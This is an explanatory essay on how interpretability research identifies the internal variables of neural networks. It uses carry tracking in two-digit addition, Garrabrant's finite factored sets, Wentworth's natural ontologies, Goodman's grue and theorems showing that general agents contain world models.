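# Identifying the internal concepts and variables of learned systems

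## Background: models, variables and activations

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, such as text in which it must predict the next word. Its designers do not specify which quantities it computes between input and output. A network that predicts chess moves may or may not track where the pieces stand, and a network that adds numbers may or may not carry the one. Finding out which quantities a network tracks is a central task of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks do by their internal workings. The task draws on statistics, the theory of causation, and old philosophical questions about what makes one thing stand for another.

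### From input to activations

The simplest networks are stacks of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a fixed non-linear function (a common one turns every negative number into zero). For an input $x$,

$$h_1 = f(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = f(W_2 h_1 + b_2),$$

and so on up to the output. The lists $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are activations. An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input, treated as a vector, which means as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input. If a network holds anything about the particular sum it is working on, the activations are where it holds it.

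Most language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or numbers: Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, takes "17" as one token, while Google's Gemma 2 takes it as "1" and "7". The transformer looks up a starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through its layers, and each layer adds its result to the vector it received. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream: the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In a simplified form adapted from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, the stream $r$ at token position $t$ goes from layer $\ell$ to the next by

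$$r_t^{(\ell+1)} = r_t^{(\ell)} + A_\ell\big(r_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, r_t^{(\ell)}\big) + M_\ell\big(r_t^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The attention term $A_\ell$ brings in information from earlier token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term $M_\ell$ is a small network that works on one position at a time, and people usually call its units the transformer's neurons. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ in the vocabulary, and the formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

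Applying the layer equation repeatedly shows that the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Dozens of layers therefore write to the same list of numbers. In large models that list can have tens of thousands of entries, but space is still limited. Elhage and colleagues noted that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

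### Why the weights do not settle the matter

Anyone who has a network's weights can replay every multiplication it performs, and can measure and alter every number in it exactly. In that sense, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, people already know all the low-level causal facts about the network. This is unusual for a science. Nobody can measure every molecule of the atmosphere, for example. But billions of weights don't show how to group the numbers into quantities that would explain why the network gave a particular answer. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, make the same point about a complete mathematical description of a language model as one composite function, which would be correct but useless as an explanation of what the model does in a given case.

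The single entries of a residual stream vector are not the quantities to look for, for a reason that Elhage and colleagues gave. If we apply any rotation $R$ to the space, replacing every stream vector $r$ with $Rr$ and every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WR^{-1}$, each layer computes $(WR^{-1})(Rr) = Wr$, as before. If we also rotate what the layers write, the network behaves as before (normalisation steps need some extra adjustments), although nearly every entry of every stream vector has changed. What the 37th entry stands for therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Candidates for the network's variables have to be directions, subspaces or more complicated functions of the whole vector, and there are infinitely many of those.

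### Two-digit addition

A small example helps to fix the vocabulary. Interpretability researchers often study addition because everyone knows what the intermediate steps could be, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, includes two-digit addition among its tasks. The schoolbook algorithm needs three variables between question and answer:

- $S$, the sum of the two ones digits;
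- $C$, the carry, which is 1 when $S$ exceeds 9 and 0 otherwise;
- $T$, the sum of the two tens digits.

The answer is $10(T + C)$ plus the last digit of $S$. For 17 + 25, $S$ is 12, $C$ is 1 and $T$ is 3, which gives 40 + 2 = 42.

A variable is a quantity that can take different values in different cases. For instance, $S$ runs from 0 to 18. A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible value, and the probabilities add up to 1. If both ones digits are random, 45 of the 100 possible pairs sum to more than 9, so $C$ is 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 with probability 0.55. The carry is a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain or predict observations but that is not itself observed. It doesn't appear in "17 + 25" or "42", but it explains why the answer starts with 4 even though 1 and 2 make 3.

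Two variables are independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable when this holds once the third is known: $P(A, B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C)$. Let all the digits be random, and let $L = T + C$ be the part of the answer to the left of its last digit. Then $S$ and $L$ are not independent, because a large $S$ produces a carry, which raises $L$ by 1. But they are conditionally independent given $C$, because $S$ affects $L$ only through the carry.

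A causal model is a set of variables, each computed from others by a stated rule, on which one can intervene. The schoolbook algorithm is one example. In the basic form that Geiger and colleagues define, an intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant and leaves all the other rules unchanged. Setting the carry $C$ to 0 in 17 + 25 gives 30 + 2 = 32. Observing that $C$ is 0 would imply that $S$ is at most 9, but setting $C$ to 0 leaves $S$ at 12. Causation also has a direction, so overwriting the answer with 32 does not change the carry. Millière and Buckner adopt a general criterion from the philosopher James Woodward, under which $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if and only if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or its probability distribution, with all other variables held fixed.

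Other algorithms give the same answers without a carry. A table with 8,100 entries could store the sum of every pair of two-digit numbers. Another algorithm could compute $10T + S$, which turns 17 + 25 into 30 + 12. If we added a line to this second algorithm that computes $C$ but never uses it, its answers would still match those of the schoolbook algorithm on every input. The two would differ only under intervention. For 17 + 25, setting $C$ to 0 would leave the modified algorithm's answer at 42 but change the schoolbook algorithm's answer to 32. A sceptic could fairly object that the 1 in 12 is just the carry under another name, and the same objection arises with real networks.

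### Four questions about the carry

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly. Can an observer read the carry from its activations? Does the network use the carry? Is the schoolbook algorithm the only fair description of what the network does? Does the variable mean what people mean by "carry"? These questions are easy to confuse, and experiments on arithmetic show why they should be kept separate.

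It is easiest to show that a variable can be read from a network's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from those activations. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model, as it worked on sums of up to six digits, and the probes recovered the carries. Dalton then tried to change the carry by editing the activations, using pairs of problems with opposite carries into a chosen column, where flipping the carry should change only one digit of the answer. On 64 such pairs, swapping learned parts of the activations produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases for the finished model and 1.6% for an earlier training checkpoint. Copying the full activations at one layer, for the eight tokens before the calculation, never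 produced it.

The model may still use the carry at other layers or positions, or in a form that these swaps do not capture, and Dalton leaves both possibilities open. But the success of the probes is weak evidence that it does, because the ones digits determine the carry. A capable enough decoder could therefore recover the carry from any activation that preserves those digits. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word.

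*MIB* tests whether a model uses a variable with an interchange intervention, which swaps in values from another input. For example, the model runs on 17 + 25 with the supposed carry features set to their values from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If those features hold the carry and the network relies on it, the answer should be 32 instead of 42. Over many such pairs, the best of five baseline methods produced the predicted output 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 and 44% in Gemma 2. *MIB* describes the Gemma result as at chance and the Llama result as a faint sign of success, and acknowledges that these models may have no carry variable.

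Replacing an activation can show that a network uses it without showing which variable it encodes. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, a task in which carries run as high as 30. Just before each digit of the answer, the model's residual stream traced out a ring, with the angle around the ring following the carry. Late in the network, but before the last layer, they replaced that one vector with its counterpart from a problem with a different carry. For one middle column, this changed the digit to the one the new carry implied in 84% of cases, which is good evidence that the network uses what the vector stores. However, to keep the comparison clean, they paired problems with the same column sum, so the vector could store either the carry or the column total (the column sum plus the carry).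 If the column sum is 23 and the new carry is 5, the digit becomes 8 whether the vector held "carry 5" or "column total 28". The paper notes this ambiguity and says that pairs whose column sums end in different digits would resolve it.

Llama 3.1 may add numbers without carrying. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of its 8-billion-parameter version that compute sums on circles. On a circle of period $P$, the number $n$ sits at the angle $2\pi n / P$, so adding numbers amounts to adding angles, and full turns make no difference. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, places 17 at positions 1, 2, 7 and 17 on the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. Adding 25 moves these positions to 0, 2, 2 and 42, which together identify the answer, 42, without a step that checks whether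 7 + 5 exceeds 9. Steering the activations along these circles changed the model's answers as predicted, even on questions about months and weekdays, but only when the circles were scaled up tenfold, which suggests that they are not the whole mechanism. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports a related scheme in three mid-sized models, with numbers arranged on a helix.

Yet Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, also fits a description in terms of digits. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) identified separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds. When they ran the model on 347 + 231 with the ones group set to its values from 261 + 512, only the last digit of the answer changed, from 578 to 573. Across 200 pairs, the intervention produced the intended change in 51% of cases for the ones digit and 33% for the tens. These pairs involved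 no carries, so they cannot show how one column affects the next, which is where a digit-by-digit algorithm and a circular one would differ. Both descriptions have some causal evidence, but neither covers everything the models do.

Even a variable that behaves like a carry may not be the carry that children learn. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how the model Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They argued that it tracks a continuous "carry potential", the value of all the columns to the right measured in units of the current column. In two-digit addition this would be $S/10$, where $S$ is the sum of the units digits, which gives 1.2 for 17 + 25 and 0.9 for 15 + 24. Rounding down gives the ordinary carry, so potentials of 0.9 and 0.2 both mean no carry. In Qwen3-4B, however, activations with a potential near 0.9 lay closer to the cases that do carry,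 and the model's errors clustered in the zones between. Wen and colleagues explain those errors as noise that pushes the potential over a threshold. Their evidence is mostly about how the activations are arranged, so it is stronger on what the model stores than on how the model uses it. But if they are right, a probe for the ordinary carry can correctly return 0 while leaving out the information that predicts when the model will get the sum wrong.

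These questions matter more for systems whose answers people cannot check than for addition, where anyone can check the sum. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes that the strategies models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us". Someone who knew an agent's variables could compare what it believes about its surroundings with what it reports. They could also state a goal in terms of those variables, which requires finding the variable, if there is one, that represents the thing they care about. Researchers call the problem of finding it the ontology identification problem.

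## An ontology as a way of dividing a model into variables

In alignment research, an agent's ontology is the set of variables that its world model divides into, a narrower meaning than in philosophy, where ontology is the study of what exists. The world model is whatever inside the agent lets it predict how its environment behaves. The simplest precise version of such a division is a factoring, which writes each possible state as a combination of the values of several variables. For example, the 64 squares of a chessboard factor into eight files and eight ranks, so a file and a rank are enough to name any square. But the same states usually factor in several ways.

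### Four states, three factorings

Consider a noisy line that carries a single bit. Let $X$ be the bit sent and $Y$ the bit received, and let $Z$ be 1 if the line flipped the bit and 0 otherwise. The four possible states, written as $X$ followed by $Y$, are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Any two of the three variables determine the state. For example, $X$ and $Z$ are enough because $Y$ can be worked out from the bit sent and whether it flipped. One engineer might think in terms of sent and received bits, and another in terms of sent bits and errors. They would have different ontologies, but they could still agree on the probability of every state, and then they would make the same predictions about the line.

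| State ($X$, $Y$) | $Z$ | Fair sender | Biased sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 01 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

Suppose we want the two variables to be independent, so that an agent can store and update each one without considering the other. If the sender sends 0 half of the time and the line flips one bit in ten, this rules out the pair $X$ and $Y$. Independence would give the state 00 a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but its actual probability is 0.45. $X$ and $Z$ are independent, since 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 is the actual probability of their state 00, and the other three states work out in the same way. $Y$ and $Z$ are also independent, because the received bit is 0 half of the time whether or not the line flipped it.

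Now suppose the sender sends 0 in 80% of cases. $X$ and $Z$ are still independent, so the probability that a 0 is sent and not flipped is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. But $Y$ and $Z$ are no longer independent, because about 31% of received 1s are errors, against 3% of received 0s. Only the factoring into $X$ and $Z$ still gives independent variables. It also requires the fewest numbers. Specifying four probabilities that add up to 1 takes three numbers, while an agent that uses $X$ and $Z$ needs only two, the 20% chance of sending a 1 and the 10% chance of a flip.

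Independence is a reason to prefer one factoring, but it doesn't make the others false. Someone at the far end of the line sees only $Y$, so they have good reason to keep a variable for it.

### Finite factored sets

The standard theory of how to infer causes from data, due mostly to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, starts from a list of variables and their joint probabilities. It then looks for causal graphs that fit the pattern of independence in the data. In these graphs, an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objected that the results depend heavily on the choice of variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may then reason from the wrong variables. And if the list for the noisy line contains only $X$ and $Y$, Pearl's method finds that they are dependent but cannot tell whether $X$ affects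 $Y$, $Y$ affects $X$, or something else affects both. Because $Z$ is not on the list, the method never tests whether $X$ is independent of it. In *Finite Factored Sets*, a talk transcript published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Garrabrant calls taking the list as given "kind of cheating", while also praising Pearl's theory as a great advance.

Garrabrant's alternative starts with only a set of states and treats every variable definable on it as equally legitimate. A variable is a partition, which divides the set into non-overlapping parts, one for each value. $X$ is the partition {00, 01}, {10, 11}, and $Z$ is {00, 11}, {01, 10}. The talk describes a partition as a question about a hidden state, with the parts as the possible answers. Four states allow 15 such questions, including the trivial one with only one answer.

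A factorization is a set of non-trivial partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each always leaves exactly one state in common. All the parts of a factor must therefore be the same size. The four states have four factorizations: the three pairs above, and a trivial one with a single factor that separates all four states. Eight states have 1,681 factorizations, and twelve have more than 13 million. A set with a prime number of states has only the trivial one. The carry in two-digit addition cannot be a factor of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, because it splits them into groups of 45 and 55. It is still a valid variable, but it has to be computed from the factors.

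Once we have chosen a factorization, the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values determine the value of that variable. If the factors are $X$ and $Z$, the history of $X$ is $\{X\}$, the history of $Z$ is $\{Z\}$, and the history of $Y$ is $\{X, Z\}$. Two variables are orthogonal when their histories share no factors, as with $X$ and $Z$. One variable is before another when its history is a subset of the other's, and strictly before when its history is a proper subset, as with $X$ and $Y$.

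"Before" here refers to the order of dependence, not to time on a clock. The talk illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to the state of their neighbours. If the factors are the cells of the starting board, the history of a cell's state contains nine starting cells after one step and 25 after two. Two cells are orthogonal if their histories don't overlap. Garrabrant compares the histories to light cones in physics, which contain everything that could have influenced an event.

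Conditional orthogonality takes more care because new information can make independent factors dependent. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two independent coin flips. Once we learn that the coins match, either one determines the other. The paper therefore defines the history of a variable given an event $E$ as the smallest set of factors that determines the variable within $E$ and allows $E$ to be written as one condition on those factors plus a separate condition on the rest. "The coins match" cannot be split this way, so the first coin's history given a match includes both coins. Two variables $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal given $W$ if, for every value of $W$, their conditional histories share no factors.

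The main theorem connects these definitions to probability. $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal given $W$ if and only if

$$P(u, w)\,P(v, w) = P(u, v, w)\,P(w)$$

for all values $u$, $v$ and $w$ and for every probability distribution in which the factors are independent of one another. (The equation is ordinary conditional independence, multiplied out so that it still makes sense when $P(w)$ is zero.) One direction is not surprising, since variables with separate histories draw on separate sources of randomness. The converse took Garrabrant about eight pages. It rests on the fact that the probability of each state is a product of the factors' probabilities, which turns the equation into a polynomial. A polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove a stronger version, in which the independence only has to survive every sufficiently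 small change to the factors' probabilities.

Observations, however, come from a single distribution. To infer an order in time from them, we have to assume that the independence we see reflects orthogonality rather than coincidence, and we have to consider every factored set that could lie behind the observed states, including those with hidden factors. In the biased sender example, $Y$ and $Z$ together determine $X$, so every factor in the history of $X$ is in the history of $Y$ or of $Z$. Since $X$ and $Z$ are orthogonal, their histories share no factors, so the whole history of $X$ must lie within that of $Y$. The same reasoning, with $X$ and $Z$ exchanged, puts the history of $Z$ within that of $Y$. Since $Z$ varies, its history contains at least one factor, which is not in the history of $X$. The history of $Y$ is therefore strictly larger than that of $X$, so the sent bit comes before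 the received one.

So two binary variables can be enough to infer a direction. As Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens had already inferred causes from independence between functions of two binary variables, but Lee and Spekkens's method covers only that case. Pearl's method can find some orderings that factored sets can't, because it assumes more at the start.

With the fair sender, the same argument leads to a contradiction. $X$ is independent of $Z$, which puts $X$ before $Y$, but $Y$ is also independent of $Z$, which puts $Y$ before $X$. Since $X$ and $Y$ together determine $Z$, $Z$ must share a factor with at least one of them. One of the independences must therefore be an accident of the sender's exact fairness, but the probabilities don't show which. Garrabrant regarded the extreme case, four equally likely states in which all three pairs are independent,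 as a major obstacle, and also left open whether any general procedure can decide which orderings follow from a given set of independences.

### When one variable is a function of others

Causal graphs have a related problem, which the carry example shows. Recall that $S$ is the sum of the ones digits, $T$ the sum of the tens digits, $C$ the carry, and $L = T + C$ the answer without its last digit. The natural graph is $S \to C \to L$. Pearl's rule for reading independence off a graph, d-separation, is to check whether the variables we hold fixed block every path between two others. Here it correctly implies that $S$ and $L$ are independent given $C$. But $C$ and $L$ are also independent given $S$, because $S$ determines $C$. The graph does not show this, since an arrow runs directly from $C$ to $L$.

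A graph is faithful to a distribution when it shows every independence in the distribution. In this example, no graph can be both faithful and correct. D-separation obeys the intersection rule: if $S$ and $L$ are separated given $C$, and $C$ and $L$ are separated given $S$, then $L$ is separated from $S$ and $C$ together. A graph that showed both independences would therefore imply that $L$ is independent of the ones digits, which is false. Garrabrant and colleagues make the argument with a set of measurements, their mean, and a noisy copy of the mean. It applies generally when one variable summarises others, as temperature summarises the motion of gas particles. Such cases are common in neural networks, because every activation is a function of the input.

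Researchers usually defend faithfulness by arguing that it fails only through unlikely coincidences. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the standard example, in which one variable affects another by two routes and the effects exactly cancel. If we drew the effect strengths at random, exact cancellation would have probability zero. But near-violations are much more common, and with limited data they look the same as exact ones. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three frameworks, cites a result by Uhler and colleagues that distributions close to a violation can take up a substantial share of all distributions. In the noisy line example, if the sender sends 0 in 51% of cases, $Y$ and $Z$ are no longer independent, but the error rate is 9.6% among received 0s and 10.4% among received 1s. Detecting that difference reliably would take tens of thousands of transmissions.

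The carry case does not depend on a coincidence, because $S$ determines $C$ whatever the probabilities are. Approximate determinism is also common. According to *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), almost deterministic relationships should be expected wherever a dataset contains near-duplicates, such as climate readings from neighbouring points on a grid.

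Factored space models avoid the problem by not making variables into nodes. They represent the set of states as a grid with one axis for each independent factor, and any function on the grid counts as a variable. In the addition example, if we take $S$ and $T$ as the axes, the carry has the history $\{S\}$ and $L$ has the history $\{S, T\}$. Given $S$, the carry is fully determined, so its conditional history is empty and it is orthogonal to $L$. Given $C$, the history of $L$ shrinks to $\{T\}$, so $L$ is orthogonal to $S$. The model therefore represents both independences correctly. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that whenever some graph captures a distribution's independences perfectly, some factored space model does too, but that the converse is false.

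They call this kind of orthogonality structural independence, and it can differ from statistical independence. Suppose we encode a message by combining it bit by bit with a random key, in the way that $X$ and $Z$ combine to give $Y$. The coded text is statistically independent of the message, so nobody could learn anything about the message from the coded text alone. But the two are structurally dependent, because the coded text is computed from the message and the key.

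None of this picks out the right factors by itself. Any distribution has a factored space model with only one factor, which doesn't divide anything. The framework also needs someone to supply the set of possible states, which is already hard for a system as complicated as a room with a table in it.

### Why a bottle and not half a bottle

In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks why a water bottle seems like a natural thing to single out but its left half does not. Both are specific pieces of matter, and a model that tracked the left and right halves separately would lose no information. Wentworth sorts the possible answers by whether they concern translation between agents, the structure of the environment, or the structure of minds.

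One reason to want translatable variables is that words are useful only if they pick out roughly matching variables in the speaker and the listener. A learning agent has a similar need, because it will want its old concepts and goals to keep working after its model of the world changes. Half-bottles are hard to translate, if only because "left" depends on where the speaker is standing. Wentworth aims to guarantee that one agent can express its variables in terms of another's by using natural latents, which are variables that meet certain statistical conditions. But the need to communicate can't fully explain why agents treat some things as objects, since an animal that never communicates has to do this too.

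The structure of the environment could explain that. In an ideal gas, small errors in measuring the particles grow so fast that soon only a few summary quantities, such as temperature and pressure, are useful for prediction. Agents with very different goals would all end up tracking these quantities. According to a more general result, which Wentworth calls the Telephone Theorem, information that passes through many layers in turn is eventually lost unless nearly all of the layers preserve it almost perfectly.

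The argument for solid objects is slightly different. Another of Wentworth's posts, *specialization is a driver of natural ontology*, describes a pencil as a good object partly because all its parts turn together, and a squirrel as one partly because its cells share a genome. The left half of a bottle is also coherent by this standard, but it moves exactly as the right half does. A model with a variable for each half therefore contains two variables that almost always agree, much like the sent and received bits.

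A reader objected to the squirrel example. If the squirrel's legs turned out to belong to a different species living in symbiosis with the rest, people would still see one animal, because it searches for food and keeps itself warm as a unit. Another reader replied that a shared genome is a very natural dividing line. That is probably true for a geneticist, but the exchange suggests that the environment contains several good dividing lines and that an agent's purposes help determine which one it uses.

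The structure of minds matters if most of the weight settings that let a network do its task well also lead it to pass information between its parts in similar ways. Separate training runs would then tend to arrive at the same internal variables. Wentworth acknowledges that this might be false, but researchers can test it on trained networks, and they have begun running experiments to look for separate factors in the networks' activations.

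Wentworth hopes to show that all three approaches give the same answer, which would be strong evidence that the resulting variables are natural. But the methods could also agree because people kept only those that return familiar categories. A commenter on *specialization is a driver of natural ontology* who works in single-cell epigenetics said that when a method for grouping cells fails to reproduce the family tree researchers expect, they conclude that the method or the data must be at fault. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a sympathetic introduction to Wentworth's work, admits that nobody knows much about whether reality strongly favours certain factorings or "every mind is just freestyling".

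### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised the best-known test for claims of this kind in 1955. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence that all emeralds are green therefore seems to support equally well the claim that all emeralds are grue, which implies that any emeralds not examined before that date are blue. Mentioning a date doesn't disqualify the definition of "grue", because people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would need to mention a date to define "green".

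Garrabrant offers a partial answer, using a simplified version. A symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with the number and the colour chosen independently. It is grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and bleen otherwise. This has the same structure as the noisy line, with colour as $X$, number as $Z$ and grueness as $Y$. Unless the colours or the numbers are split exactly evenly, colour and number are the only independent pair among the three, and colour is strictly before grueness. This gives some content to the intuition that colour is the more basic property. It also avoids the symmetry between the definitions, because it depends on how often each kind of symbol occurs, not on which words are defined first.

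It does not solve Goodman's original problem. The proof that $X$ comes before $Y$ requires $Z$ to vary. In Goodman's problem, the date of examination plays the role of the number, and $Z$ has not varied because every observation so far was made before the cutoff date.

Wentworth's three kinds of reason don't settle the matter either. A grue-speaker can translate to and from our colour words because, given the date, colour and grueness each determine the other. The appeal to the structure of the environment relies on the kind of generalisation that Goodman wanted justified. It seems to favour green because we think an emerald's colour depends on its chemistry and not on when someone digs it up, but we believe that by generalising from emeralds already examined. Mind structure might explain why people and networks generalise from green, but it wouldn't show that they are right to.

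Some philosophers reply that green really is a better category than grue. Sider, in *Writing the Book of the World*, holds that some expressions "carve at the joints", meaning that they match the structure of reality, while expressions like "grue" do not. If so, there is a fact about which categories are better, and all these tests can be treated as ways of detecting it. But Sider's joint-carving terms are the ones needed to state the most fundamental facts about the world, and "water bottle" is not one of them. His view needs a further account of why bottles are better than half-bottles.

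### Divisions that shift with context

Everything so far assumes that an agent divides its model in one fixed way. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2*, a research note from September 2025, argues that ordinary concepts don't work like that. A glider in the Game of Life is a small pattern of live cells that moves diagonally across the board. Anyone who watches the game soon sees it as an object, but it isn't made of a fixed set of cells. Dogs differ in how many biological cells they have, and the number in a single dog changes from day to day. The words in a newspaper occupy the same columns in every issue but refer to different parts of the world each time.

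Factored sets can represent "there is a glider on the board", because it is either true or false in every possible run of the game. But its history would include more or less the whole starting board, so we would learn very little from it about what a glider is. The note's author tried something similar, defining such objects as functions of the entire world, and found that it "got very clunky very fast". A commenter suggested adding variables that control how other variables relate to each other. For example, a glider's position would determine which cells to check for its shape. This seems like the right sort of repair, but an agent's ontology would then have to include rules for when each division applies, as well as a list of variables.

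A commenter on *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* used the same point to argue against the idea that the structure of minds will lead us to human concepts. If people regroup their concepts from one context to the next, then parts of a network that always exchange information in the same way can't correspond simply to those concepts. How to divide up a world model would then be a choice that the model doesn't determine.

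Another commenter proposed a fourth kind of reason for preferring one division over another, that it makes the model easier to understand. Two programs can behave identically even if one consists of long functions that each do ten things and the other of short functions that each do one. The second program is easier for a programmer to reason about. But training mostly rewards a network for its outputs, and the commenter expected that the networks best at their tasks would often resemble the first program.

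## Whether learned systems hold world models, and whether these come in parts

An agent can have an ontology, in the sense used here, only if it has a world model to divide. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that loops of perception and action can produce intelligent behaviour without an internal model of the surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that agents competent at a wide enough range of goals must have a world model.

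### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The agent always sees the current state, the probabilities never change, the agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. Richens and colleagues count any estimate of all these probabilities with bounded error as a world model.

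The agent receives a goal and chooses actions, always making the same choice in the same circumstances. The simplest goals name states or actions to reach now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal strings several of these together, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the string. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The agent does not have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best chance that any agent could have. The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent was built or trained. Its choices alone then fix an estimate $\hat{P}$ for which

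$$\left|\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) - P(s' \mid s, a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big(1 - P(s' \mid s, a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the estimate comes from giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with probability 0.3. Its goal is to push the door 20 times and have it open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The two options require different first actions, so the robot's first move shows which it is pursuing. It can always get back to the door for another push, so only the door affects its chances. When $r$ is 5, the robot should choose more than five openings, which has a 58% chance. When $r$ is 6, it should choose at most six, which has a 61% chance. A perfect robot therefore switches at 6, and 6 out of 20 gives the door's probability, 0.3. An imperfect robot may choose the worse option when the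 odds are close, which makes the switching point less exact and is why the error depends on $\delta$.

Under the bound, greater goal depth can make up for lower competence. In the door example, an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 101 yields an estimate within about 0.07 of the true probability. An agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate, but on goals of depth 1,001, yields a similarly accurate estimate. If the door opened only once in a thousand pushes, however, the first agent's estimate could be off by nearly five times the true probability, so a very capable agent can still hold little information about unlikely transitions.

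Real agents rarely have a guaranteed success rate on every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which made the bound useless. But the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agents did well on average.

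Short-sighted agents are an exception. If every goal must be achieved immediately after the first action, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. A second theorem shows that no procedure can usefully bound the transition probabilities by observing such an agent, even an optimal one.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the main theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. (An agent allowed to fail half of the time could toss a coin over each either-or goal, which would reveal nothing.) For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that with these goals the error shrinks faster with depth. The theorem holds even when the agent can't see the state,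 because the goals still refer to the hidden states. An agent can pursue them by moving at random after its first choice, and may succeed without knowing it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which all states looked alike could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world behind its observations.

These theorems show that an agent "contains" a world model only in the weak sense that someone who could query the agent at length could work out the transition probabilities. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would also contain a model in this sense. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses a model, for example to plan. Still, their result is stronger than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of it.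 Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that theorem can be a rule that assigns the same action to every state.

For the study of ontologies, the more serious limitation is that the experimenter supplies the states. The goals have to be specified in terms of these states, so the extracted model is a table of probabilities for moving between them. If an agent's world had the four states of the noisy line, its choices would reveal how likely 00 is to lead to 01, but the table would be the same whether the agent tracked sent and received bits or sent bits and errors. The table also omits causes within a single moment. If the state consists of two variables that change together, almost every table of transition probabilities is compatible both with the first affecting the second and with the reverse.

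### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A model can predict the next token well without having a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions for journeys through a city's streets. Their tests rely on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the theory of simple computing machines, by which two histories lead to the same state if they allow exactly the same continuations. Two routes that end at the same intersection should therefore allow the same onward journeys.

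A model trained on random walks through the streets always passed this test when the comparison covered only the next turn. That comparison is weak, because many intersections allow the same few turns. When Vafa and colleagues compared longer continuations, the score fell to 50%. The models did worse at intersections with more two-way streets, where they often failed to recognise that two routes had reached the same place. In the board game Othello, a network trained on synthetic games passed the tests, but one trained on championship games did not.

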